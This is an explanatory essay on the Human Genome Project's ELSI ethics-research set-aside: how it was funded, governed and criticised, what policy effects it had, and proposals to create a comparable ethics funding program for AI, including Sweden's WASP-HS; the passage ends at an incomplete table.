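# An ELSI program for AI: proposals to copy the Human Genome Project's funding for ethics research

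## What did the Human Genome Project set aside for ethics research, and how was the money spent?

The Human Genome Project was the publicly funded international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its American sponsors also paid scholars to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications, through a program known as ELSI. The money came from a set-aside, which is a fixed share of a research budget that an agency may spend only on a stated purpose. The share began at 3 percent and rose to 5. Several writers now want the same rule for artificial intelligence, so it matters which budget the percentage came out of and what the program had the power to do.

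The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, which had long studied the biological effects of low-level radiation, ran the American part of the project. Their planners had good reason to expect trouble. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts that eugenics had supplied the rationale for mass sterilization by American states and had inspired the Holocaust. A map of human genes would make it easier to identify carriers of inherited disorders, and insurers might then refuse to cover them and employers might refuse to hire them. Tests would also arrive years before treatments, and the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that runs the ELSI program, describes that interval as the time when the worst harms were likely.

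### How 5 percent became law

Two feasibility studies, one by the National Research Council and one by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had already described these dangers, but nobody had suggested that the genome project itself should pay for work on them. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the project at NIH, proposed this in October 1988 when a reporter asked him a question at a press conference. According to Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, Watson committed 3 to 5 percent of the budget unilaterally. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," Watson said. People who worked with the program have disagreed ever since about his motive.

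Juengst, the first chief of NIH's ELSI branch, says people often mistakenly think that Congress imposed the set-aside. The announcement surprised the subcommittee that funded NIH, and in 1990 one of its members, David Obey of Wisconsin, pressed Watson to explain what the program was for. NIH's own leaders were also hard to persuade. A senior official asked, "Why put the cat on TV?" after Watson told a briefing of institute directors that the cat was already out of the bag.

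The Department of Energy initially had no set-aside for ethics research. Senator Al Gore learned this at a subcommittee hearing in 1989 and told a department official that the decision "will be a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not." He wanted a financial commitment comparable to that of the NIH, but not a duplicate of its program. The department then committed 3 percent of its genome research funding and stayed at that level. Juengst attributes the commitment to embarrassment.

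At NIH the promise became a legal duty in June 1993. The NIH Revitalization Act made the National Center for Human Genome Research (renamed NHGRI in 1997) responsible for reviewing and funding proposals on the "ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project," including patents. The director had to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the center's appropriated funds for this work. If too few proposals on ethical issues met the required standards in a given year, the director could certify this to a House and a Senate committee, and the minimum would not apply to such proposals that year. The provision does not mention the Department of Energy. Both the minimum and the exception remain in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, so a director cannot drop the 5 percent requirement simply by changing priorities.

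### From the budget to the grant

NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* gives the base for the percentage as the institute's extramural budget, which funds outside researchers through grant competitions. That base excludes NHGRI's in-house laboratories, genetics research funded by other NIH institutes, and all spending by companies. The 1993 Act refers to the amounts appropriated for the center's purposes, which could support a wider reading of the base.

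NIH set the first topics in a March 1989 call for applications, which covered broad questions about what concerns the research raised for individuals and society, what could be learned from precedents, and how to involve the public. A working group on ethics, which the agencies had set up that January, met formally in September, and its mission statement led to a revised call in 1990 with nine topics. These included fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, reproductive decisions, the commercialization of genetic data, and the history of eugenics. Scholars proposed their own projects within the listed topics. The institute also occasionally requested studies of specific problems, such as carrier testing for cystic fibrosis in 1991 and testing for inherited cancer risk in 1994. The Department of Energy focused more on privacy, the fair use of genetic information, and public education.

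NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000), by an advisory group that reviewed the first decade of grants, describes how NIH handled applications. NIH's Center for Scientific Review checked that each application was complete, and the ELSI staff checked that it answered the call. A panel of reviewers then scored it. The ELSI staff did not choose the panel and could only listen to its discussion. Next, NHGRI's advisory council considered whether the scoring had been fair and advised on which applications best served the program's priorities. The director of NHGRI, who was in charge of the genome project at NIH, made the final decision on every NIH grant for studying the project's consequences. The Department of Energy's procedure was looser. Its staff sent each application to three experts or assembled a panel for a batch of similar ones, and a single employee ran the program alongside other duties.

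The NIH grant process suited some scholars better than others. ELSI applications consistently scored lower than other NIH applications. The review group attributed this partly to the panels, whose members changed from round to round and had to judge work that spanned law, medicine and ethics. The standard application form required a level of detail suited to a large survey or clinical study, which may have discouraged lawyers and philosophers who worked alone. That would help explain why the program had funded so few purely legal or philosophical analyses. The group recommended trying small grants of less than $50,000 a year each. NHGRI now offers a small-grant track alongside two larger ones.

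The original design paired grants with a joint ELSI working group, which the two agencies announced in November 1990. Its members were experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine, and the clinical psychologist Nancy Wexler chaired it. The agencies paid its expenses from their administrative budgets, not from the grant money. The group advised on the research agenda, convened conferences and set up task forces, including one on genetic information and insurance, which drafted policy recommendations. It dissolved in 1997 after a dispute with the institute's leadership about its independence. Its successors have had a narrower role, reviewing the grant portfolio and suggesting priorities to NHGRI's advisory council.

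Neither the grantees nor the working group could stop, delay or regulate genome research. Congress wrote into law that the program would review and fund proposals, but gave it no authority over the laboratories. The program had little more authority over public policy, although developing policy options was one of its first stated goals. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed ELSI grants at NHGRI from the 1990s, write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that a grant program inside the NIH peer review system had neither the flexibility nor the authority to play an active part in making policy. The working group, which advised advisory councils, lacked the reach to do so.

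Juengst concedes that the arrangement ruled out any ELSI-funded debate about whether the genome project was a better use of public money than the alternatives. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, noticed that their own list of research priorities did not rate the question of whether the project should go ahead at all. They thought this unremarkable, since a project is the wrong body to fund an independent judgment of its own worth.

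### The sums

The share NIH set aside for ethics research started at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991. It came to only $1.57 million in fiscal year 1990. By the end of fiscal 1999, according to NHGRI, the institute had spent more than $58 million on more than 190 projects, and the Department of Energy had spent about $18.2 million on more than 95. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area* page calls the result the world's largest bioethics program. The department ended its part once the first genome sequence was complete, and NHGRI has continued alone.

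Much of the early NIH money went to studies of how genetic tests should enter medical practice. The reviewers of 2000 considered the portfolio lopsided because large calls for proposals on cystic fibrosis and cancer had favored narrow clinical questions over broader ones. One broader question was whether it is fair to protect people with a genetic predisposition to illness more strongly than people whose poor health comes from being born into poverty. Other grants paid for school curricula, public television series and training materials for nurses and doctors.

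Since then the set-aside has grown with the institute. Dolan and colleagues report that it was $23 million in 2021, or 5.26 percent of the $437 million extramural budget, and that the share ranged from 5.12 to 5.37 percent in the previous three years. NHGRI has treated the legal minimum as roughly the right amount. In fiscal 2023 the set-aside was $23.53 million, about fifteen times the 1990 amount without adjusting for inflation. NHGRI divides that year's spending as follows:

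| Type of award, fiscal 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research that scholars proposed themselves | $13.8 million | 60% |
| Training that scholars proposed themselves | $2.6 million | 11% |
| Research centers, the ELSIhub website and a biennial congress | $5.0 million | 22% |
| Embedded ELSI research | $0.7 million | 3% |
| Other | $1.0 million | 4% |

Embedded ELSI research puts ethicists and social scientists inside a scientific project instead of giving them a separate grant. It received only a very small share of the ELSI money, so most ELSI scholars have worked outside the laboratories whose effects they study.

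The amount a set-aside provides depends as much on the size of the budget as on the percentage. NIH's whole appropriation for 2026 is $47.5 billion, and a program the size of ELSI in 2023 would be about 0.05 percent of it.

### Copies abroad

Other countries soon adopted the idea. Canada added a program on the medical, ethical, legal and social implications of genetics to its own genome effort in 1992, and Genome Canada, a nonprofit partly funded by the federal government, has run a successor since 2000. In 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget (about €7.6 million) for such research. By 2004 the Netherlands Genomics Initiative was allocating 5 percent, split between projects proposed by researchers and a center that housed about 50 studies. Norway's research programs in biotechnology and nanotechnology have given 2 to 5 percent of their budgets to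 the same kind of work, extending the approach beyond genetics.

### The program in 2025 and 2026

The ELSI program is still running, under some strain. Congress gave NHGRI $663.2 million for fiscal 2026, according to *Director's Update*, a slide deck by the institute's acting director (Hutter, 2026). Five percent of that would be about $33 million, but the set-aside applies only to extramural funding, so the 2026 minimum must be lower, probably close to the 2023 figure. The president's 2027 budget requests $620 million for NHGRI, a cut of 6.5 percent, and a deeper cut to NIH as a whole. The House appropriations committee rejected the NIH cut and proposed giving NIH $100 million more than in 2026, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

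A change in how NIH pays for grants may matter more to applicants than these totals do. NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026) notes that NHGRI has increasingly used multi-year funding in fiscal 2025 and 2026. This approach charges several years of a project to one year's budget, which leaves less for new awards that year even if the ELSI share stays at 5 percent.

NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), dated May 18, counts more than 600 funded projects in 35 years. It also records that the institute had lost its communications staff, could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep a dedicated site. The group's members, who advise the program, described confusion at universities about what research on health disparities NIH would now support. They felt that NHGRI must tell researchers that it values ELSI work and that funding is still available.

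On the same day, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed renewing the institute's main call for applications with only minor changes. Scholars would still choose their own topics within four broad areas: the design of genomic research, its use in health care, people's values and beliefs about it, and the role of organizations and systems. Exploratory projects could run for one to three years and larger ones for up to five. The call then in force, issued by NIH (2025), was due to expire on November 19, 2026. NIH has announced plans for a successor titled *Research on the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) of Genomics*.

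## Did the program change anything, or was it marginal and co-opted?

ELSI has paid scholars for 35 years, and critics have said since the early 1990s that it changes little outside universities. They have also said that it depended on the people it studied, and that it steered scholars toward the uses of genetics and away from the question of whether to do the research at all.

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from insiders. Juengst, Boyer and McEwen ran the grants program, and Dolan works at a center it funds. Their claims of success therefore call for some caution, while admissions of failure deserve extra weight because they go against the insiders' own interests.

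### Size and policy power

In April 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations reported on how federal agencies handled genetic information. It thought the two ELSI programs were well designed for supporting research and education, but found they had no process for giving Congress timely, independent policy recommendations. The committee wanted a separate advisory commission, which Dolan and colleagues note would have been paid for with part of the ELSI grant money.

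Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, added that the working group had little standing of its own. It was temporary under federal rules, and the genome center's director could dismiss any member except the chair at will. The public could attend its meetings in principle, but nobody publicized them. Thomas Murray, a bioethicist in the group, had warned in 1992 that the public might become less vigilant if it misunderstood what ELSI could do.

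Troy Duster, a sociologist who chaired the working group for a time in 1996, thought it absurd to spend 95 percent of the money on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences when tests were arriving before treatments. "What about 50:50?" he asked. But more money would not have satisfied the House committee, since it would still have gone to scholars with no authority over policy.

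Juengst replied that the critics had mistaken the program's purpose. He called ELSI an "un-commission" because it would build up a body of knowledge and a community of people able to use it, rather than have a small panel deliberate and issue recommendations. Those people would take their findings to whoever could act on them, such as Congress, a medical society or a patients' group. He argued that a single privacy law would soon go out of date unless such a community kept working on the problem.

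His best example concerns consent. Geneticists looking for a disease gene often study many members of one family, and federal rules did not say whether they could recruit one relative through another, or alter a published family tree to hide who was in it. The working group had not listed this as a priority, but scientists and patients raised it at an ELSI conference in February 1991. A meeting the next year showed that research teams were following contradictory rules. In 1993 the NIH office that protects research subjects added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it sends to every ethics review board in the country. An alliance of patients' groups then turned the chapter into a brochure of questions for families to ask researchers.

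The working group had a success of its own on employment. It asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the Americans with Disabilities Act protected healthy people with a genetic risk of disease. The commission's first answer was largely negative. After about three years of argument involving ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, the commission agreed that the law covered all genetic testing of job applicants.

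In both cases an agency already had the power to act and only needed persuading. The program did worse when it needed Congress. In 1993 its insurance task force recommended that insurers be barred from denying health coverage because of any information about a person's health, genetic or otherwise. Wexler, as the working group's chair, briefed Hillary Clinton on the idea between courses at an awards dinner. The Clinton administration put the recommendations into its health care bill, which failed. Juengst considers such personal contacts a normal part of making policy in Washington, and he is probably right, but they are not the dependable process the House committee had asked for.

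### Independence and the dispute of 1996

Suspicions about the program's independence began with Watson's reasons for creating it. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group, reported that Watson said at a genetics policy meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done," headed by Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star and diplomat. He may have been joking. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) cites another account in which Watson said, with a smile, that he had set the money aside to "preempt the critics."

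People who worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely thought the issues were too important to leave to scientists. He also pressed for the appointment of Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist skeptical of the genome project. This supports their account, although appointing critics is also a well-known way to quiet them.

The outcome of disagreements between the working group and the genome center matters more than Watson's motives. Francis Collins, who took over from Watson in 1993, wanted practical recommendations. He at first strengthened the group by adding members and paying for two staff positions out of the budget for his new laboratories.

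The trouble began when the working group wrote a statement on the errors in *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that claimed racial groups differ in IQ. The group also planned an anthology on behavioral genetics, the study of how genes influence behavior. According to Karabin and colleagues, Collins and his staff delayed the statement and vetoed the anthology, arguing that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioral genetics.

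Andrews, who had become chair in 1995, resigned in February 1996. She accused the center of interfering with the group's budget and public positions, and said Collins had begun to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without consulting it. She also said that in one funding round all but one of the grants went to studies of two genes that Collins's own lab worked on. Collins denied that he had prevented the group from expressing opinions, but conceded that its autonomy was limited because it was not a free-standing commission.

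On April 30 Collins and Ari Patrinos, who oversaw the Department of Energy's genome research, appointed an outside committee to review the working group. The committee's findings came out that December in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*. The reviewers thought the working group's responsibilities were too broad for any single body. They were also seriously concerned that the group lacked resources and independence, and that the institute's staff had failed to share essential information with it. They proposed dividing the group's work. A smaller committee would oversee the grants, NIH would coordinate ethics work across its institutes, and a new advisory committee on genetics policy would report to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The working group's remaining members then resigned, which ended the group.

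Dolan and colleagues offer two interpretations of these events. The first is that Collins used the review to remove a group that was setting an agenda NIH did not share. An interviewee of Karabin and colleagues took this view, saying the center's leaders wanted complete control of the legislative agenda and "basically managed to kill the working group." The second is that the review moved policy work to people more likely to influence it. The Secretary did set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, and its successor advised on genetics more broadly until 2011. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe the review as part of routine five-year planning.

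The review does not look routine, because it began two months after the chair resigned in protest. But the reviewers took Andrews's complaints seriously, and a committee that advised a cabinet secretary was better placed to influence regulators than a subcommittee of the genome center's own advisers. Collins may have wanted to get rid of the group, and the change may still have helped its policy work. Either way, the group had only as much independence as the center's director allowed. The reviewers doubted that the government could house a totally independent critique of research it sponsored.

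The grants were better protected than the advice because outside panels judged the applications. Juengst lists several grantees who examined the genome project itself, including the historian Lily Kay, who criticized its conceptual foundations, and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who analyzed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. One geneticist told Juengst it was the only federal science program he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it." Juengst knew of one case of political interference, in which NIH canceled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, then reinstated it after a national controversy.

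Some critics avoided ELSI funding, including the Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group that said it would not seek the money because it wanted to keep its views independent. Juengst admits that gratitude or worry about future funding might influence grantees, but he thinks the effect would be too subtle to do much about. He suggests watching for systematic differences between the opinions of funded and unfunded scholars.

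### The questions scholars did not ask

The program took the value of genome research for granted, as Juengst acknowledged. Adsit-Morris, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Unbounding ELSI*, argue that this assumption limited everything that followed. They borrow the term "bounded justice" from Melissa Creary, a scholar of health equity, for efforts at fairness that include more people in an institution without changing what makes it unfair.

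Adsit-Morris and colleagues give the example of the HapMap, an international project of the early 2000s that charted how DNA varies among human populations. ELSI researchers consulted the communities that gave samples, in what was then the largest use of ELSI money and staff in genomics. Adsit-Morris and colleagues say these consultations never addressed the deeper questions of how and why scientists should divide people into groups. This criticism is only partly fair, because according to Boyer and McEwen, ELSI experts helped decide which populations to include and wrote guidelines for naming them, so that users of the data would not confuse ancestry with popular ideas of race. The consultations also slowed the project, which frustrated some geneticists. But the experts were advising on how to carry out a project that others had already decided on.

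Embedding ELSI researchers in a scientific project can narrow the questions further. Karabin and colleagues trace this arrangement to a $30 million study, run from 2000 to 2006, of whether doctors should screen the general population for hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron. NIH's call for proposals specified the ELSI researchers' questions and methods and the stages at which they would work. They surveyed participants about whether screening was acceptable, whether they had suffered discrimination and how the results affected their families, but did not study people who might have refused to take part. Most of those surveyed accepted screening and none reported discrimination, which the scientists took as support for using genetics more widely in medicine.

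Yet medical bodies later recommended against screening everyone for hemochromatosis. They cited weak evidence of benefit and concerns about cost, insurance and the psychological effects of results, so the ethical concerns did influence the outcome. Embedded researchers also changed medical advice in a later project on genome sequencing in clinics. Some clinicians there believed they had a duty to tell patients about any finding that might be medically relevant, even if the patient did not want to know. ELSI researchers urged restraint, and Boyer and McEwen credit the researchers' work with several revisions to the guidelines of the American College of Medical Genetics.

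ELSI work once helped hold back an entire research project, though not the Human Genome Project, which funded it. In the early 1990s population geneticists proposed a Human Genome Diversity Project to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a 1993 workshop William Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant, correctly predicted that people in poorer countries would object. NIH and the Department of Energy declined to support the project until its organizers had better relations with the people they hoped to study. Juengst calls this a case of ethics putting the brakes on a juggernaut. Ethics could slow this project because it had no large budget yet and its intended subjects were objecting. Neither was true of the Human Genome Project.

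A generous budget can also draw scholars away from other subjects. When someone asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, he answered that it was much more likely to distort research in bioethics. The bioethicists Rachel Fabi and Daniel Goldberg, cited by Dolan and colleagues, argued in 2020 that funders' preference for genetics and other new technologies disproportionately harms people of color, because it neglects problems that matter more to them.

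Other critics think ELSI researchers were too hard on genetics. They say that writing about technologies that barely exist leads scholars to describe possible harms without evidence of how likely those harms are. They call this "ethics hype" and fear that it misinforms the public and produces bad policy. Clinical geneticists complained in the 1990s that ELSI studies made genetic information seem uniquely frightening, which could itself increase stigma. Boyer and McEwen reply that enthusiasts for genomics did at least as much to exaggerate the power of genes. They add that some of the work that looked most speculative, such as early studies of altering human embryos, later proved the most useful. The insurance task force had argued against treating genetic information as a special category.

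### What the program can take credit for

Mikami's *From reading to writing genomes* presents the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 as the leading example of a law that resulted from ELSI debate. The Act bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and employers from using it in hiring, firing or promotion.

ELSI scholars contributed to policy on genetic discrimination at several stages. Some of the earliest grants went to lawyers and bioethicists who studied how insurers and employers might discriminate. The Clinton bill failed, but part of the insurance task force's argument survived in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which stopped group health plans from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition when the person was not ill. The Department of Energy's program paid for a model law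 on genetic privacy, which legislators introduced in Maryland in 1995. Dolan and colleagues also give ELSI research some credit for President Clinton's 2000 ban on genetic discrimination against federal employees.

Other people did at least as much to pass the 2008 Act. Representative Louise Slaughter of New York introduced a bill against genetic discrimination in health insurance in 1995 and kept trying for 13 years. Patients' groups lobbied for protection, and one coalition of them took over the cause when the insurance task force disbanded. Collins, who had been at odds with the working group in 1996, repeatedly urged Congress to act, while business groups resisted. President George W. Bush signed the Act in May 2008, 18 years after the ELSI program began and five years after the genome project ended. No one can show that the Act depended on ELSI research, but the history supports Boyer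 and McEwen's more modest claim that the early studies provided a foundation.

The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A health insurer cannot reject a healthy woman because she carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer, but the Act does not stop a life insurer from doing so. It also does not protect people from discrimination over a disease they already have. ELSI's own task force had wanted health insurers to ignore all information about a person's health, so the best-known success attributed to ELSI was narrower than what the task force had recommended. Congress came closer to that recommendation in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which stopped health insurers from rejecting people who were already ill.

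The program's part in the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling on gene patents was less direct. The American Civil Liberties Union helped bring the lawsuit against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer. The Court ruled that a company cannot patent naturally occurring DNA merely by isolating it, but can patent some DNA made in a laboratory. ELSI research informed a report by the Secretary's advisory committee on genetics, and the report became part of the evidence in the case. The reviewers had proposed a committee of this kind, so this gives some support to the kinder reading of the events of 1996.

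Congress named patents as a subject for the ELSI program in 1993, but Boyer and McEwen concede that the program had no major influence on patent policy until it began funding larger research centers in 2004. One of these centers, at Duke University, brought together the necessary scientific, legal and economic expertise.

The clearest example of ELSI research changing practice is in the rules on consent. Researchers used to assume they could reuse stored tissue without asking the donors if they removed the names. ELSI-funded studies challenged this assumption. In 1995, after a meeting that Boyer and McEwen describe as "sometimes explosive," a group of ELSI scholars and scientists recommended that researchers obtain new consent or a formal waiver. Many scientists protested that this would cost money and slow their work. But the recommendations became the basis for many of today's standard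 procedures, and the same reasoning influenced NIH's policy on sharing genomic data. A later ELSI study found that most donors were willing to let researchers reuse their samples but wanted to be asked.

The genome project changed its own methods too. In 1995 its staff realized that most of the DNA for the first human reference sequence would come from a single person. Scientists saw little harm because the sample carried no name, but ELSI scholars pointed out that someone might still identify the donor and learn about the health risks of the donor's relatives. The two agencies then recruited more donors under a new consent procedure. NIH could change the rules for research it paid for without waiting for Congress or a court, an advantage the program lacked on insurance or patents.

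Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, makes a broader claim for ethics research in an interview in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026). She discusses He Jiankui, the scientist who announced in China in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Nelson concedes that ethical debate did not stop He, but she credits ELSI with the many earlier conversations that allowed the international community to say almost immediately that the experiment was wrong.

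The condemnation was quick, but ELSI deserves only part of the credit for preparing it. Hanna traces an important distinction in the debate, between treating a patient's own cells and making changes that children will inherit, to *Splicing Life*, a report that a presidential commission issued in the early 1980s, years before ELSI existed. The program later paid for work on inherited changes. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to create children with edited genes until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Critics of He Jiankui could cite that statement three years later.

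The scientists who objected also had ordinary medical reasons. He Jiankui said he edited the girls' genes to protect them from HIV, which their father carried, but doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus. Scientists would probably have objected quickly even if nobody had funded an ELSI program. He Jiankui had access to the same warnings as his critics before he began, and most of the world learned of the experiment only after the twins were born.

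## Who has proposed an ELSI program for AI, and has anyone built one?

Nelson used the example of the gene-edited twins to argue that AI should have its own version of ELSI, a proposal she set out in *Science* in 2025 under the title "An ELSI for AI." Other writers had already suggested parts of it. In 2016 one asked for a fixed share of AI research money, and later writers cited the genome project as a model.

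### Nelson's proposal

Brigitte Nerlich, in Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*, summarizes Nelson's proposal as four principles: ethics research should be integral to AI work, its funding should be sustained, communities should have a central role, and researchers should gather evidence rigorously. Nelson justifies the proposal by citing recent failures, including therapy chatbots that gave bad guidance, false medical information, and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. She sees these as signs that systematic safeguards are missing rather than as isolated technical faults.

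"Sustained funding" is vaguer than the genome program's 5 percent. Nerlich mentions no percentage, and Nelson gave none when she discussed the idea with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in February 2026. She also didn't say who should administer the money or which budget it should come from. The choice of budget matters because 5 percent of a government's AI grants would be a very different sum from 5 percent of what companies spend on AI.

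In their interview, Nelson told Green that an ELSI for AI would help with what she calls "thick alignment." Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want in a way that fits human values. Nelson describes the technical version of this work as thin, a "bare minimum." She takes "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" to mean describing people's relationships and interactions in detail before trying to explain them.

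Nelson's main example is the chatbot. A company can test one on a range of inputs, find that the outputs are reliable, and release it. People then use it as a therapist or a companion, and some young users have harmed or killed themselves. Nelson thinks companies should have expected people to use chatbots this way, because it is natural to do so. Under thick alignment, people from several disciplines would consider such uses and harms before release and while the product is in use. She does not claim that this would prevent every harm.

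Nelson contrasts the response to these deaths with the quick condemnation of the gene editing. After a suicide, she says, people are still arguing over whether the chatbot or the child was responsible. She hopes earlier discussion would produce a clearer shared judgment. But people disagree partly about the facts, because it is often hard to establish how far a chatbot contributed to a death, whereas nobody disputed that He Jiankui had edited the embryos. Nelson's fourth principle, gathering evidence, may do more to settle such cases than early debate about values.

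Her work in government suggests what she means by community engagement. While she helped lead the White House science office, her team spent most of a year consulting the public before drafting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles issued under President Biden. They announced the effort in a *Wired* article that ended with an email address, and they held online discussions led by civil society groups. Each member of the team also kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. The principles were basic, such as that people should have some privacy and should know when an AI system helps decide whether they get a mortgage or a job.

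Nerlich also wants the public to have a say in how developers build AI systems. Communities might, for instance, help decide whether a model should aim for fairness across groups as well as accuracy. In some projects patients have helped design algorithms related to their own disease, and OpenAI has paid teams to devise ways for the public to influence decisions about generative AI. Alaska's Tribal Health System is developing frameworks based on ELSI so that AI respects local values. But most public participation still concerns how people use AI and what its interfaces look like. Nerlich doubts that methods from genetics will transfer easily to the mathematics behind AI.

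Nelson told Green that AI needs regulation, but that she did not expect the United States to pass a law regulating it. Instead, she tries to persuade companies to consult the public by appealing to their own interests. They want people to adopt their products, and she argues that adoption will stall while half the public or more distrusts the technology. She adds that some companies privately want common rules so that they would not have to compete by cutting corners.

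Watson's promise was voluntary too, but he controlled the budget, and Congress later made it binding. A company that funded ethics research to improve its reputation could stop as soon as the research became embarrassing.

Nelson is also working on a second way to influence developers, through government purchasing. In 2023 she started the AI Policy and Governance Working Group with colleagues from Google DeepMind and other companies. Its members are academics, former policymakers and people from AI companies, some worried about human extinction and others about harms already happening. The group is now studying how governments buy AI. Nelson points out that governments have leverage when they buy and could ask for a public benefit in return, such as wider access to health information. Her model is the way governments agreed to buy COVID-19 vaccines in advance to reduce the companies' risk.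 The purchasing idea is separate from her ELSI proposal, but it would give public bodies some power over developers, which ELSI researchers never had over genome laboratories.

### Proposals for a fixed share

*Shaping tomorrow's smart machines* (Shelton 2016) reports that Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, called for 10 percent of research funding in AI and robotics to go to studying and adapting to the effects of intelligent machines on society. That is twice the genome program's share. Wallach made the recommendation at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in February 2016, nine years before Nelson's article.

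The abstract of Wallach's talk, AAAS's *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, does not mention the genome project. Wallach argued that the spending was needed because AI researchers and scholars in fields such as law, risk analysis and engineering safety seldom knew of each other's work, so they missed chances to collaborate and repeated what others had done. The 10 percent would also pay for "managing" the effects of AI, which goes beyond research. Wallach did not say in the abstract whether the rule would apply to government grants, company spending or both.

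Wallach wanted a separate committee to coordinate the oversight of AI and robotics, favoring industry standards and professional codes of conduct over laws and regulatory agencies. The outside reviewers of the ELSI working group had proposed a similar division in 1996, with one body to oversee grants and another to advise on policy. A committee that favored voluntary standards would still have had trouble with a company that ignored them.

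In the best-known call for a share of AI budgets, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other researchers concerned with safety proposed in 2024 that companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not base the figure on the genome program. The share is more than six times ELSI's and would apply to companies, but much of the money would go to technical work on making AI systems reliable and controllable. A company could spend a third of its budget on that work without studying how its products affect employment or teenagers, which is the kind of question Nelson wants researchers to ask.

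### The genome project as a model

The journalist Arthur Allen applied the ELSI precedent to AI well before Nelson did. In the Politico article *There’s a reason we don’t know much about AI*, Allen (2019) wrote that the American government used to study the ethical and social problems of new technologies but had stopped. Professors and think tanks funded by technology companies were examining AI, but John Wilbanks of the research group Sage Bionetworks told him this was happening "outside the policy infrastructure." Allen presented ELSI as a good precedent for federal action.

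An ELSI program only partly answers Wilbanks's complaint, because ELSI grantees were also largely outside the policy process. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, told Allen the program was valuable for a different reason: the money was "a symbol" that NIH took ethics seriously, and a warning to other geneticists to watch their own conduct. If Kohane is right, a set-aside could affect scientists' behavior even if nobody acted on the research it paid for. The effect would presumably be strongest when the money came out of the scientists' own budget, since they would notice the cost.

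Nelson wants to copy the scrutiny that accompanied the genome project, but Lilian Coral, who runs the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, is more interested in copying the project's cooperation. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral (2024) calls on universities, national laboratories and companies around the world to develop AI's benefits together, as scientists did with the genome. The essay is partly a reply to the heads of AI companies who in 2023 compared the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. Coral thinks that comparison has encouraged people to hoard access to AI and to concentrate only on reducing risk.

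### Sweden's program for the humanities and social sciences

Three features made the Human Genome Project's ethics program unusual: its share of the money was fixed, that share came from the same budget as the science, and the law protected it after 1993. A funder's own binding rules could offer similar protection. Sweden and the Netherlands both pay for substantial research on the social effects of AI, but neither country's program has all three features.

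The larger program, WASP-HS, is Swedish. It is a companion to the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), Sweden's main AI research effort, which began in 2015 and gets most of its money from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. Two related foundations announced WASP-HS (the HS stands for "humanity and society") in June 2019. According to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Wallenberg Foundations Launch Initiative for Humanistic and Social Scientific Research in AI* (2019), it would study the ethical, economic, legal and social aspects of AI and its effects on work.

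WASP-HS now has about 250 researchers and doctoral students, according to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS*. The program's director, the sociologist Christofer Edling, says a problem may look solved technically, but something else often happens once people start using the solution. This is close to Nelson's point about thick alignment. In 2025 the program gave just over SEK 142 million to five groups for five years of research. Uppsala University's *Funding for research clusters in AI to understand AI’s societal impact* (2025) lists their subjects as culture and memory, the labor market, politics, the welfare state, and regulation. The labor market group will study what happens to employees when software automates some of their tasks or takes over parts of hiring.

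The foundations have committed SEK 765 million to WASP-HS for 2019 to 2031. WASP puts its funding at SEK 7.2 billion, including contributions from universities and industry. The social program's budget is therefore about 11 percent of the technical program's. Setting aside 5 percent of WASP's funding, following the genome model, would have provided SEK 360 million, less than half of the WASP-HS commitment.

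But the foundations promised a sum of money and not a percentage, and the technical program has since grown much faster:

| | Plans in 2019 | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
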